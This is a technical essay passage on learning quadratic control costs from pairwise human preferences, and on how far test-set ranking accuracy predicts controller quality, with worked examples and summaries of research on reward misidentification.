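Hsu and Mazumdar give sharper rates for Gaussian differences with equal variances. Let ε be the error in the direction of the weights (0.1 is about 6 degrees), and let β be the typical size of a cost difference on the Bradley-Terry scale. A larger β means more reliable answers. At β = 10, for example, at most 8% of answers contradict the person's own cost. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the required number of comparisons grows as follows:

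| Reliability of the answers | Comparisons needed | With D = 24 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| β up to about 1 | D/(β²ε²) | 2,400 at β = 1 |
| β between about 1 and 1/ε | D/(βε²) | 480 at β = 5 |
| β above about 1/ε, including error-free answers | D/ε | 240 |

The last column is useful only for comparing rows, since the constants can be far from 1. For error-free answers, the proven minimum is (D − 1)/(8eε) comparisons, where e ≈ 2.718, or about 11 in this case.

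This minimum comes from a counting argument. The planes of n comparisons cut the space of weights into at most 2(en/(D − 1))^(D−1) regions, far fewer than the 2ⁿ possible answer patterns. To locate the weights within ε, the answers must distinguish roughly (1/ε)^(D−1) directions, so n must grow in proportion to D/ε. Halving ε takes twice as many answers if they are error-free, or four times as many if the person errs at a fixed moderate rate.

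Unequal variances sharply increase the number of answers needed. In the two-weight example, estimating the second weight to within 10% requires locating the weights within 0.048 radians if the variances are equal. If the standard deviations are 1 and 0.01, it requires locating them within 0.001 radians in the rescaled space. At the rates above, the tighter tolerance takes about 48 times as many answers if they are error-free, or about 2,300 times as many if they are moderately noisy.

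In the setting of Canal and colleagues, several people can share the work of answering questions. If there are at least about as many people as features, each needs to answer on the order of f questions instead of f². *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) shows that when each person answers far fewer than f questions, the answers generally give no information about the shared matrix, even with infinitely many people, because each person's unknown ideal can account for their few answers. An exception is when the items have low-dimensional structure, since each person can then help determine the matrix on a small subspace.

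A controller's target is known, which removes that obstacle, so even a single answer rules out some weights. The difficulty in control is that different engineers may not share the same Q and R. One may care more about speed and another about motor effort, and weights fitted to their pooled answers would be a compromise that represents neither.

Choosing the questions is a more promising way to save effort. If only one ratio is unknown, the answers are error-free, and a researcher can construct a pair that ties at the middle of the remaining range, each question halves that range. Ten such answers narrow it by a factor of about 1,000. El Hasnaouy and colleagues chose pairs partly for near-ties, and their controllers learned from 40 pairs settled about as quickly as one learned from 300. But they measured the variety of the pairs by distances between trajectories, and distant trajectories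 can still have similar moments. They also couldn't compare the learned weights with a true cost, because their simulated person judged runs by settling time.

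## How much does a test-set percentage say about ranking?

The previous section calculated how wrong the weights can be at a given accuracy, assuming the accuracy was known. In practice, researchers estimate it from a limited set of pairs, and the estimate depends on how hard those pairs are to order and whether their trajectories also appeared in the training pairs. Both factors matter in the masses experiment, where the best learned cost ordered 499 of 500 test pairs correctly.

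### The score to beat

Random weight matrices ordered 82.6% of those test pairs correctly, so a learned cost can improve on them by at most 17.4 percentage points. The cost learned from 20 pairs scored 92.0%, which closes 54% of the gap between random matrices and a perfect score. An accuracy of 95.0% closes 71% of the gap, and 99.8% closes 99%. In the settling-time experiment, the 20-pair cost whose controller settled more slowly than those from random matrices closed only 44% of the gap, a less reassuring figure than its 90.6% accuracy.

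The baseline is uncertain. In the settling-time experiment it was 83.17%, which is not a whole number of pairs out of 500, so it is probably an average over several random draws. Krupa and colleagues don't report how much accuracy varied between individual random matrices.

Random matrices probably do so well because many of the pairs are easy to rank. The trajectories had different random starts, and under the same LQR controller, doubling the starting state quadruples the cost, whatever the weights are.

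In the one-state machine, a rule can rank most pairs correctly without using any cost weights. Suppose the true weights are q = r = 1 and the controllers have gains between 0.3 and 0.9. A long run that starts at a distance of 1 then costs between 1.62 and 2.14, so a run that starts over 15% farther away than another always costs more. If the starting distances are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, 87% of pairs differ by at least that much. The rule "prefer the run that started closer" ranks all of these pairs correctly and at least half of the rest, for an accuracy of over 93%. But it does no better than chance when both runs start in the same place.

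For the masses, the direction of the starting state matters as well as its size. Krupa and colleagues don't report how this rule would score, but it would be a useful second baseline because it takes almost no computation.

*Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction* (Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri, 2026) reports a similar weakness in tests of models that predict, for example, whether a drug acts on a protein. Advanced models scored well on ordinary test sets, but so did baselines that ignored the drug and used only how often the protein had appeared in positive examples. When the researchers rebuilt the test sets so that each drug and protein appeared about equally often in positive and negative examples, these baselines fell to near chance and most other models also dropped sharply. A trajectory that starts close to the target resembles a protein with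 mostly positive examples, because people prefer it to most alternatives.

### Should both runs start in the same state?

El Hasnaouy and colleagues avoid these easy pairs by comparing only trajectories with the same start. They argue that losing to a run from an easier start doesn't show how a trajectory compares with alternatives from its own start.

At each step, an MPC controller chooses among plans that all begin in the machine's current state, so it never has to rank runs with different starting states. A test set full of pairs that start in different states mostly measures an ability the controller doesn't use.

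The argument is weaker for training, because mixed-start pairs can reveal what same-start pairs hide, such as the number s that can be added to both Q₁₂ and Q₂₂ for the cart. Suppose the abrupt run starts at 1.8 instead of 2, with all its pushes reduced by 10%, and compare it with the gentle run from 2:

| Run | Cost at s = 0 | Cost at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, from 1.8 | 11.34 | 8.10 |
| Gentle, from 2 | 11.50 | 7.50 |

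The order now depends on s, so the answer tells us something about s that no number of complete same-start runs could.

However, a person may make allowances for the head start. If they judge each cost relative to the square of the starting distance, then at s = 0 the abrupt run has a relative cost of 3.5 and the gentle one 2.9, so they prefer the gentle run. The fit doesn't include this adjustment, so it would wrongly put s above 0.21. Mixed-start pairs therefore help only if the person compares total costs. A researcher can check this by fitting with and without these pairs. If including them worsens predictions for same-start pairs, the person probably judges the two kinds of pair differently. In either case, accuracy on same-start pairs is worth reporting separately.

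### One pair in 500

The cost functions learned from 60 and 100 pairs answered 474 (94.8%) and 475 (95.0%) out of 500 test pairs correctly. If we assume for now that the test pairs were independent, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, runs from 92.7% to 96.6% for 475 correct answers and from 98.9% to 99.96% for 499. If the moment differences also vary equally in all directions, as in the previous section, the interval for 475 correct answers puts the learned weights between 6 and 13 degrees from the true ones.

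The more familiar interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy. For 499 correct answers out of 500, it runs from 99.4% to 100.2%, but accuracy can't exceed 100%. This interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against it for test sets with fewer than a few hundred data points. Even 500 points are too few when only one answer is wrong.

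Two costs tested on the same pairs can be compared more precisely, because only the pairs on which they disagree matter. If the costs were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. Even if every disagreement favours the same cost, there must be at least six for such a one-sided result to have less than a 5% probability of occurring by chance. On 500 pairs, a difference of less than 1.2 percentage points is therefore never significant at that level. Going from 60 to 100 training pairs changes the number of test pairs ranked correctly by one, and going from 400 to 1,000 changes it by two, so neither change is significant. Going from 20 to 60 changes it by 14, which is convincing only if the two costs disagreed on fewer than about 50 test pairs.

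### The best of 20

For each reported cost, Krupa and colleagues chose the fit, out of 20, that scored highest on the test pairs, so its score is partly luck. If all 20 fits had a true accuracy of 95% and made their errors independently, the best would score about 96.8% on average. If their true accuracy were 99.0% instead, the best would have a 56% chance of making at most one error on the 500 test pairs.

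These figures overstate the bias, because fits to the same answers tend to make the same mistakes. If their scores had a correlation of 0.75, the bias at 95% would be about 0.9 points instead of 1.8, which is still larger than some of the differences between training sizes. The comparison with random matrices is also uneven, because the researchers apparently did not pick the best of 20 for the baseline.

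The usual remedy is to choose among the fits using one set of held-out pairs and report accuracy on another. When each answer takes an expert's time, one can instead choose the fit with the lowest training loss, which requires fewer answers because the choice uses no held-out pairs.

### Fifty trajectories make only 1,225 pairs

The description by Krupa and colleagues suggests that the training and test pairs came from the same 50 trajectories. If so, and if repeats were allowed, 1,000 random training draws would cover about 684 of the 1,225 possible pairs, so about 56% of the test pairs would also be training pairs.

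The order of many of the remaining test pairs would follow by transitivity, since a cost that ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. With error-free labels, 1,000 random comparisons of 50 trajectories determine the order of about 95% of all pairs, either directly or through such chains, and 400 determine the order of about 80%. The costs learned from 400 and 1,000 pairs reproduced every training label, so they couldn't have misordered any pair whose order those labels determine.

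On this reading, the 1,000-pair cost was effectively tested on about 25 pairs and misordered one. The 400-pair cost was effectively tested on about 100 and misordered three. Accuracies of 96% and 97% are still good, particularly since the unsettled pairs tend to be trajectories with neighbouring ranks, which are the hardest to order. But 24 correct out of 25 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 80% to 99%.

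The test also becomes easier as the training set grows, because more of the test trajectories have already appeared in training pairs. Each random pair includes a given trajectory with a probability of 1 in 25. After 20 training pairs, about 44% of the trajectories haven't appeared, so only about 31% of test pairs contain two trajectories that were in the training data. After 100 training pairs, that share is about 97%. Some of the rise in test accuracy from 92.0% to 99.8% may therefore come from this overlap.

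Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, measured this effect for seven methods that predict whether two proteins interact. They sorted test pairs by whether both proteins, one, or neither had appeared in training, and found that accuracy differed significantly between these classes. Random splits obscured these differences because both proteins had appeared in training for over 99% of test pairs, compared with only 19.2% of all possible pairs of human proteins. Park and Marcotte recommend reporting accuracy separately for each class, but accept an ordinary random split when predictions are only needed for items seen in training.

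A controller always produces new trajectories, so the relevant class of test pairs is the one in which neither trajectory appeared in training. A trajectory-disjoint split measures accuracy on this class by dividing the trajectories into training and test sets before pairing them. With 30 of the 50 trajectories for training and 20 for testing, there are 435 possible training pairs and 190 test pairs, while the 600 pairs that mix the two groups are left out or scored separately. The accuracy gap between classes may well be smaller than for proteins, because a quadratic cost with 24 weights has limited capacity to memorise 50 trajectories. Krupa and colleagues' data could show whether it is, but they report only one accuracy figure per cost.

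Ahmadian and colleagues object that fully disjoint splits are often impractical in biology because they discard too much data. This matters less in control, where a simulator can generate new trajectories in seconds. Human labels still take time to collect, but labeling a new pair of trajectories takes no longer than labeling an old one.

### How many independent pairs is that?

Even in a disjoint test set, pairs are related if they share a trajectory. One unusual trajectory can cause several errors, so errors tend to come in groups, and the intervals above are too narrow.

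Statisticians call an average over all pairs from a set of objects a U-statistic. Clémençon, Bellet and Colin (2015), in *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization*, give the variance when we average over only B randomly drawn pairs:

(1 − 1/B) × (variance of the average over all pairs) + (1/B) × (variance of a single pair).

Labelling more pairs shrinks the second term, but the total can't fall below the variance of the average over all pairs, which depends on the number of trajectories. With 50 trajectories, the average over all 1,225 pairs equals the mean of the averages from every way of splitting the trajectories into 25 non-overlapping pairs. It is therefore at least as precise as a test on 25 independent pairs, but possibly not much more precise.

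For a fixed cost function with an accuracy of 95%, 500 independent pairs would give a standard error of 1.0 percentage point. If the 500 pairs come from 50 new trajectories, the standard error is between about 1.2 and 4.5 points. The higher figure applies when a few trajectories account for most of the errors. In a middle case, where each trajectory has its own error rate and these rates average 5% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error is 1.8 points, nearly double the figure for independent pairs.

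Researchers can reduce this problem when they design or analyse the test. *Learning from Networked Examples* (Wang, Guo and Ramon, 2014) proposes weighting the pairs so that the weights of all pairs containing any one object add up to at most 1. This stops a trajectory that appears in many pairs from dominating the average. The paper's guarantee then depends on the total weight, which is at most 25 for 50 trajectories.

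Same-start pairs allow a simpler correction. The pairs from one start form a cluster, and different clusters share no trajectories. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for test questions that come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. With these, the pairs in a cluster count as one observation if their results are perfectly correlated and as separate observations if they are uncorrelated. For a test set with ten pairs from each of 50 starts, the standard error at 95% accuracy would be between 1.0 and 3.1 points, depending on that correlation. Using more starts with fewer pairs each would be best.

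### When people contradict themselves

A perfect score was possible in the masses experiment because a formula produced all the labels, but it usually isn't possible with human labels. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis prove in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* that no ranking rule can have a lower error rate than the average probability of the less likely answer. For example, if a person gives the less likely answer to one pair in ten, even their true cost function scores only 90%.

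Noise also compresses the differences between costs. If a person's answers are wrong 10% of the time, regardless of the pair, the accuracies from the masses experiment would on average become:

| Cost | Accuracy with error-free labels | Accuracy with 10% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random matrices | 82.6% | 76.1% |
| Learned from 20 pairs | 92.0% | 83.6% |
| Learned from 100 pairs | 95.0% | 86.0% |
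| Learned from 1,000 pairs | 99.8% | 89.8% |

The last row is close to the ceiling of 90%, although someone who compared it with 100% would think the cost was poor. (The costs in this table learned from error-free answers. Training on wrong answers would also make the costs themselves worse.)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, labeling mistakes are concentrated on pairs with similar costs. If the costs differ by 0.5 in half the test pairs and by 5 in the other half, the highest expected accuracy is 81%. Compared with the true cost, a learned cost that misorders one of the close pairs gets 0.24 fewer labels right on average, while one that misorders a pair with a gap of 5 gets 0.99 fewer right. Noisy labels therefore make accuracy less sensitive to misordered near-ties.

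Asking a person some questions twice gives an estimate of the ceiling on accuracy. If they give the same answer 82% of the time, without remembering the earlier one, the ceiling is between 82% and 90%. It is 90% if they are equally unreliable on every pair, and 82% if they guess on 36% of the pairs and never err on the others. A learned cost that scores 85% might therefore be close to the ceiling or five points below it.

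### Kendall's tau, log-loss and the size of the errors

Some researchers report Kendall's tau instead of accuracy. It is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of misordered ones, divided by the total. If there are no ties, tau is twice the accuracy minus 1, so 95% becomes 0.90 and 99.8% becomes 0.996, and tau adds no information to accuracy on the same pairs. A coin toss would have a tau of zero on average, but the random matrices in the masses experiment would still have a tau of 0.65. Calculating tau separately for each starting state is more useful. The rule that prefers the closer start has a tau of over 0.87 on the mixed one-state pairs, but it can't order any pair of trajectories with the same start.

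Log-loss adds information because it penalises a cost function more for a confident mistake than for an uncertain one. It is the cross-entropy loss from the fit, calculated on held-out pairs. Krupa and colleagues train with this loss but report only accuracy on the test pairs. Suppose a cost function orders 95% of pairs correctly, and assigns the correct order a probability of 90% on those pairs and 40% on the others. Its log-loss is then 0.146. Multiplying all its weights by ten leaves every order unchanged but raises the log-loss to 0.204, because the mistakes become much more confident.

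Log-loss is sensitive to the scale of the learned cost function, which is useful when people's answers are noisy. When the labels are error-free, however, the regulariser mostly determines that scale. Before using log-loss to compare two cost functions learned from such labels, a researcher should multiply each by the constant that gives it the lowest loss on a separate set of pairs.

Log-loss can also separate costs that order every pair the same way. Two of the costs for the sluggish one-state controllers had r/q = 1 and r/q = 7. If q = r = 1 is correct and the person follows the Bradley-Terry model, they prefer a gain of 0.3 to a gain of 0.2 in 68% of answers. The wrong cost, with q = 1 and r = 7, predicts 59%. Both costs have an accuracy of 68% on this pair, but the expected log-loss is 0.627 for the correct cost and 0.645 for the wrong one. This difference is small and would take about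 440 answers to this question to reach two standard errors.

When the true cost is known, as in the masses experiment, the most direct addition is to report accuracy by cost gap. The table shows what to expect if the moment differences are Gaussian with equal variances, as in the previous section. It sorts the pairs by the difference between their true costs:

| Overall accuracy | Closest tenth of pairs | Second tenth | Third tenth | Other 70% |
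|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82.6% | 54% | 62% | 70% | 91% |
| 95.0% | 65% | 88% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 99.8% | 98% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

On the closest pairs, the cost with 95% overall accuracy is only 11 points better than the random matrices and 33 points worse than the best cost. If a real cost had the same overall accuracy but made many of its errors on pairs with large gaps, either its weights would be wrong in a way this model doesn't capture, or the person's preferences would not be quadratic. In the settling-time experiment, where no quadratic cost can order every pair correctly, the equivalent analysis would sort the pairs by difference in settling time. Misordering two runs that settle one step apart is a much smaller error than misordering two that settle ten steps apart, but the 94.2% accuracy that Krupa and colleagues report counts both errors equally.

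## Does a cost that ranks held-out pairs well also control well?

A cost that ranks held-out pairs well also controls well if its weights are close to the true ones. For LQR, a small error in the weights causes a small error in the gain, and regret grows only with the square of that error. But weights can score 100% on held-out pairs and still be far from the true ones, and the resulting controller may then be much worse than the best one.

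### Small errors in the weights

A closely related result concerns errors in the model of the machine. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, consider an engineer who knows Q and R but has only estimates of A and B, and designs the LQR controller as if the estimates were exact. If each estimate is off by at most ε, and ε is small enough, the regret is at most a constant times ε². The constant grows as the optimally controlled machine gets closer to instability. The error in A and B typically shrinks like 1/√N with N measurements, so the regret shrinks like 1/N.

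In preference learning, A and B are known and the errors are in Q and R. A short calculation gives the same square law. Let x'Sx be the lowest possible true cost from state x. For any run that ends at the target,

true cost = x(0)'S x(0) + Σ (u + Kx)'(R + B'SB)(u + Kx),

where K is the best gain and the sum runs over the steps. The first term is the best achievable cost, so the second is the regret. It adds up the squared departures from the best input, −Kx. The learned gain changes smoothly with the learned weights, so halving a small error in the weights roughly halves the departures and quarters the regret.

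Errors in the weights are also safer than errors in the model. An LQR controller designed for the right A and B always brings the machine to rest, whichever positive definite Q and R it uses, while one designed for the wrong A and B may make the real machine unstable.

For the one-state machine with true weights q = r = 1, the best gain is 0.62. The table shows the effect of learning the right q but the wrong r. The last column covers the six same-start pairs formed by the four sluggish controllers from an earlier section, which have gains from 0.05 to 0.3.

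| Learned r | Gain K | Extra true cost | Sluggish pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.00 | 24% | 6 of 6 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 22% | 6 of 6 |
| 1.1 | 0.60 | 0.05% | 6 of 6 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 3.0% | 6 of 6 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 18.6% | 6 of 6 |
| 7 | 0.31 | 28% | 6 of 6 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 79% | 5 of 6 |

An error of 10% in r adds almost nothing to the cost. At r = 1.2 the extra cost is 0.19%, nearly four times as much as at r = 1.1, as the square law predicts. The first six rows all have perfect accuracy, but their extra costs range from 0.05% to 28%.

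If the moment differences vary equally in all directions, the angle between the learned and true weights is proportional to the share of misordered pairs. Regret grows roughly with the square of that angle, so cutting the share to a third should cut regret to about a ninth. In the masses experiment, going from 400 to 1,000 training pairs cut the share of misordered test pairs from 0.6% to 0.2%, but the excess cost fell only to about a third, from 4.3% to 1.3%. This is only weak evidence against the squared relationship, because the two shares come from just three errors and one error, and the controller was MPC rather than LQR.

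### The controller leaves the test pairs behind

Researchers test a ranking on pairs of trajectories they supply. A controller instead searches all the trajectories the machine could follow and takes the one with the lowest learned cost. That trajectory need not be close to any in the test set. In the table, the runs in the six test pairs have gains of at most 0.3, while the controllers built on the costs that ranked every pair correctly have gains from 0.31 to 1.00, so no pair includes a run like the ones these controllers produce.

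This is an example of distribution shift, in which a model is used on different data from those it was tested on. Here the optimisation causes the shift. To improve on the behaviour in the data, a controller has to produce trajectories unlike those in the data, so it relies on the learned cost where no one has checked it.

In this example, any cost that correctly orders every pair with gains up to 0.3 leads to a gain between 0.3 and 1. Regret is largest at 0.3, where it is 32%. The learned controller is therefore never worse than the best run in the data, and anyone who wants to improve on sluggish controllers can safely use it.

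When the test runs include good controllers, a learned cost can rank every pair correctly and still produce a controller worse than the best run. Suppose the test runs have gains up to 0.5, and the best of them costs only 3% more than the optimum. A learned cost with r near zero orders every pair correctly, because higher gains are better throughout this range, but its controller has a gain of 1 and costs 24% more than the optimum. Comparing a gain of 0.5 with a gain of 1 would expose the error, but the data don't contain that pair. The query-synthesis method of El Hasnaouy and colleagues adds such pairs by letting the person judge the learned controller's own runs.

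### Input limits and short plans

Limits on the input can reduce the effect of errors in the weights. Suppose the one-state machine starts at 4 and its input must stay between −1 and 1. For all the weights considered here, MPC with a long enough plan applies the largest allowed input until the state reaches 2, so the weights affect only the rest of the run. The best possible cost is 33.6. Learning r near zero gives a cost of 34, which is 1.1% higher, compared with 24% higher without input limits. Learning r = 5 gives 34.7, or 3.1% higher, compared with 18.6%. If the machine starts within 1 of its target, none of these controllers reaches the limit, and the increases are again 24% and 18.6%.

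When plans are short, the true weights can give a worse controller than other weights. Krupa and colleagues leave the final state of a plan out of the cost, so the last planned input is always zero. With the true weights and a two-step plan, the one-state machine has a gain of 0.5, and its cost over an unlimited run is 3% above the minimum. With r = 0.62, the same two-step controller has a gain of 0.62, which is optimal. An engineer who chose the cost that better predicts preferences would therefore pick the true weights and get the worse controller.

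This effect fades quickly with longer plans. With three-step plans, the gain is 0.6 and the loss is below 0.1%. The effect may matter more for the three masses, because the ten-step plans used by Krupa and colleagues last two seconds and the slowest oscillation takes about five. A final-state matrix like the one El Hasnaouy and colleagues use can represent the cost of what happens after a plan ends, but the fit must then estimate that matrix well.

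### Preferences that no quadratic cost fits

So far we have assumed that the person's preferences follow a quadratic cost. If they don't, the quadratic cost that ranks the test pairs most accurately may not give the best controller, even when those pairs cover every relevant run.

Suppose that an engineer compares nine runs of the one-state machine, with gains of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. They prefer higher gains up to 0.6. Above 0.6 the motor makes an alarming noise, so they rank those runs below all the others, with 0.9 last. The nine runs form 36 pairs:

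| Learned r (with q = 1) | Pairs ordered correctly | Gain of the resulting controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 24 of 36 (67%) | 0.60 |
| 2.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 0.46 |

The second cost has the highest accuracy possible for any r, but the first produces the engineer's favourite controller. Raising r assigns a higher cost to noisy runs, which ranks more of the pairs containing a noisy run correctly, but it also moves the minimum away from 0.6. Fitting a cost to all the pairs uses its limited flexibility on runs that a good controller would never produce.

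If the same engineer had compared only runs with gains up to 0.3, all of them quiet, a cost with r = 0.01 would have ordered every pair correctly. Its controller has a gain of 0.99, so it would be noisier than any of the nine runs. The 32% limit on regret no longer applies, because it depends on the person's preferences being quadratic. The settling-time experiment with the masses showed a milder form of this problem, since a cost with 90.6% accuracy produced slower controllers than random weights did.

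### Three ways to score a learned reward

Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, sort the measures that robotics researchers use into three classes. Parameter-based measures correspond to recovery and include alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights. Reward-based measures correspond to control and include regret. Predictive measures, such as pair accuracy, correspond to prediction. Wilde and Alonso-Mora call predictive measures indirect and note that they depend on the validation set. Their two theorems concern the parameter-based and reward-based measures.

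The first theorem shows that the robot can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward even when alignment is arbitrarily close to 1. For example, let the true weights be (1, 1) and the learned weights be (1, 0.9), which gives an alignment of 0.9986. Suppose the robot can follow either of two trajectories, with features (c, 0) and (0, 1.1c). Their true costs are c and 1.1c, but their learned costs are c and 0.99c, so the robot chooses the second and loses 0.1c. This loss grows without bound as c increases.

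This result does not hold for LQR when the errors are small. For any cost that is linear in its weights, the regret is at most the error in the weights times the distance between the moments of the chosen trajectory and those of the best one. In the example above, that distance stays large however small the error is, as long as the robot picks the wrong trajectory. But slightly wrong weights in LQR give only a slightly different trajectory, so the distance shrinks with the error and the regret shrinks as their product. For one machine and a bounded set of starting states, the regret therefore goes to zero as the alignment approaches 1.

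With a quadratic cost, a linear machine and simple limits on each input, the best plan changes continuously with the weights. Obstacles can make it jump. Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe a planner that keeps taking the tightest detour around one side of an obstacle over a range of weights, then switches to the other side when the weight on path length is high enough. MPC can do the same if its constraints exclude a region in the middle of the space.

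The second theorem shows that even if the learned weights achieve nearly all the available reward in training, they achieve almost none on some new test tasks. In one of the paper's examples, a vehicle trades path length against jerkiness, and the user weights the two equally. Two estimates put 40% and 60% of the weight on path length, so they are equally well aligned with the user. For one destination, the first estimate achieves 98% of the best possible reward and the second achieves 92%. For another, the first achieves 95% and the second yields the user's optimal path.

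Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew random weights for three robot tasks and compared the measures over 1,000 combinations of user and task instance for each task. The average rank correlation between alignment and relative reward was only 0.42 to 0.56, depending on the task. The correlation between relative reward in training and in testing averaged 0.45 for a vehicle that had to avoid people, 0.76 for simulated driving, and 0.80 for an arm that served drinks. Because the weights were random rather than learned, these correlations cover the whole range of possible weights and might differ among weights that a good algorithm would learn.

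A quadratic cost can have the same transfer problem. In the one-state machine, learning r = 0.01 instead of 1 raises the true cost by 22%. If the motor is then replaced with one that moves the state only a tenth as far for the same input, the true cost is 4.4 times the best possible, because the learned cost barely penalizes effort and its controller pushes the weak motor very hard. Sometimes an error in the learned cost does much less harm after transfer. For the cart with Q equal to the identity and R = 0.25, adding 1 to both Q₁₂ and Q₂₂ does not change the original controller. On the cart whose controller acts twice as often, starting from rest, the same error raises the true cost by only 0.8%.

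There is also a limit on how badly a quadratic cost can transfer. Suppose that the learned price of every state and every input is between a and b times the true price. The learned cost of every trajectory is then between a and b times its true cost. The controller picks the trajectory with the lowest learned cost, so

true cost of its choice ≤ (b/a) × lowest possible true cost.

This bound holds for any machine and any limits on its inputs, as long as the controller plans the whole run. For r = 0.01, b/a is 100, and the weak motor's factor of 4.4 is well below that. The bound is useful only if b/a is small, and neither alignment nor pair accuracy guarantees this. In the masses experiment, raising one force weight from 0.2 to 0.64 would turn the weight vector by only 0.36 degrees, but b/a would be 3.2.

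### What a low test error guarantees

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that, in reinforcement learning, the worst-case regret is low if the learned reward's expected test error is low enough. But for any fixed expected test error, there are realistic data distributions under which a learned reward has that error and still leads to large regret. How low the error must be therefore depends on the data distribution. Fluri and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to distribution shift during optimisation, and they find similar problems with regularisation methods of the kind used to train language models.

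For pair accuracy, even an error of zero isn't always low enough, as the sluggish runs showed.

When a test covers every pair of trajectories, a cost with zero error identifies the best trajectory, but one with a very small error may not. Suppose the machine can follow 1,000 trajectories from some start, and a learned cost ranks the worst one first and orders the other 999 correctly. The cost misorders only 999 of the 499,500 pairs, so its accuracy is 99.8%, but a controller that minimises it will always choose the worst trajectory from that start.

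Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion about language models. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and a learned reward picks one. They measure the learned reward's error by how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two answers drawn from the model is better, counting a tie under only one of the two rewards as half a disagreement. A small pairwise error does not ensure small regret in expected true reward, but it does ensure a high win-rate, which is the probability that the chosen answer beats an ordinary one, if N is well tuned and the model produces good enough answers often enough.

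The 1,000 trajectories show why the two criteria differ. If we draw ten at random and keep the one with the lowest learned cost, the worst trajectory has a 1% chance of being among them, so the win-rate falls by only about one percentage point. But if that trajectory's cost is a million higher than the others', the average regret is about 10,000. With 1,000 random draws, the chance of including the worst trajectory rises to 63%, so the win-rate falls substantially too. Sriraman and Block warn about the same effect at large N, and propose a variant that penalises answers the model would rarely give.

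LQR and MPC search all available trajectories, so they correspond to very large N. The size of a loss also usually matters in control, since an engineer would not accept a machine that does slightly better than usual in 99 of 100 runs and destroys itself in the other.

Unlike a neural network, a quadratic cost can't move one arbitrary trajectory to first place without reordering the rest, because it has only a few weights and each affects every trajectory. The b/a limit, which also doesn't apply to a neural network, rules out choosing an extremely high-cost trajectory when a low-cost one is available, unless some learned weight is extremely wrong relative to another.

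There are also positive results for more flexible rewards. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) study one-off choices from a fixed set of actions. They prove that the regret of taking the action with the highest learned reward is at most a constant times the cube root of the squared reward error. The bound improves if people clearly prefer the best action in most situations, because a small error in the reward can't change the choice when the best action is much better than the alternatives. In the extreme case, the bound is proportional to the squared error itself.

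In LQR, the best input is never much better than every alternative, because inputs vary continuously. Small errors still do little harm, because the controller chooses a slightly wrong input whose true cost is nearly the same. Luo and colleagues' bound also doesn't involve the distribution shift described above. It starts from the error in the reward across the available actions, which a pair test on a narrow set of trajectories doesn't measure.

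### Robots that spun and flailed

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, produced some of the clearest experimental examples of high accuracy with poor control. They trained neural-network rewards for three simulated tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. The trajectories came from expert controllers with various amounts of added noise, and the true reward supplied the labels. Each learned reward was fitted to 52,326 preferences. The researchers then trained one controller on the learned reward and another on the true one, and averaged the results over three runs:

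| Task | Test accuracy | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The training algorithm did maximise the learned rewards, so the fault was in those rewards. Tien and colleagues checked this by scoring both controllers with the learned reward. In all three tasks, the controller trained on the learned reward scored higher than the successful one. In Reacher, for example, it averaged 45.0 and the successful controller 3.4, although their averages under the true reward were −42.7 and −5.6.

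The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. The learned reward correctly ranked folded arms below arms that reached the target when both came from the test set, but it gave the highest score to an arm that was folded and spinning. The true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the control effort, while the network could also use the joint angles and speeds. Removing these irrelevant inputs greatly improved the controller and slightly improved the test accuracy. Across the experiments, though, accuracy on validation pairs did not strongly predict performance, and some rewards with over 99% test accuracy still produced poor controllers.

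In nearly all the training runs for the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. In those runs, moving the spoon further in the same direction brought it closer to the mouth, so the network learned to reward the direction rather than the closeness. The resulting controller moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studies the same problem in smaller tasks. In some, an agent carries a glass of water across a grid to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and becomes calm when it stops. Training trajectories that go straight to the goal end there with calm water, so the learned reward may be high for calm water and encourage the agent to stop anywhere. In one task, standard preference learning achieved an average return of 8.7 over five runs, with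 a standard deviation of 12.8, because the agent learned the right goal in some runs and the wrong one in others. A method that chose informative trajectories and placed them in a full ranking achieved 17.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0. Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence for this improvement as not particularly strong.

A quadratic cost with the right target can't reproduce the spinning arm or the spoon behind the head. Because Q is positive definite, the cost can't fall without limit as speed increases, and it is lowest when the machine is at rest on its target. Squaring the deviation also makes the cost the same on both sides of the target, so overshooting further can't keep lowering it.

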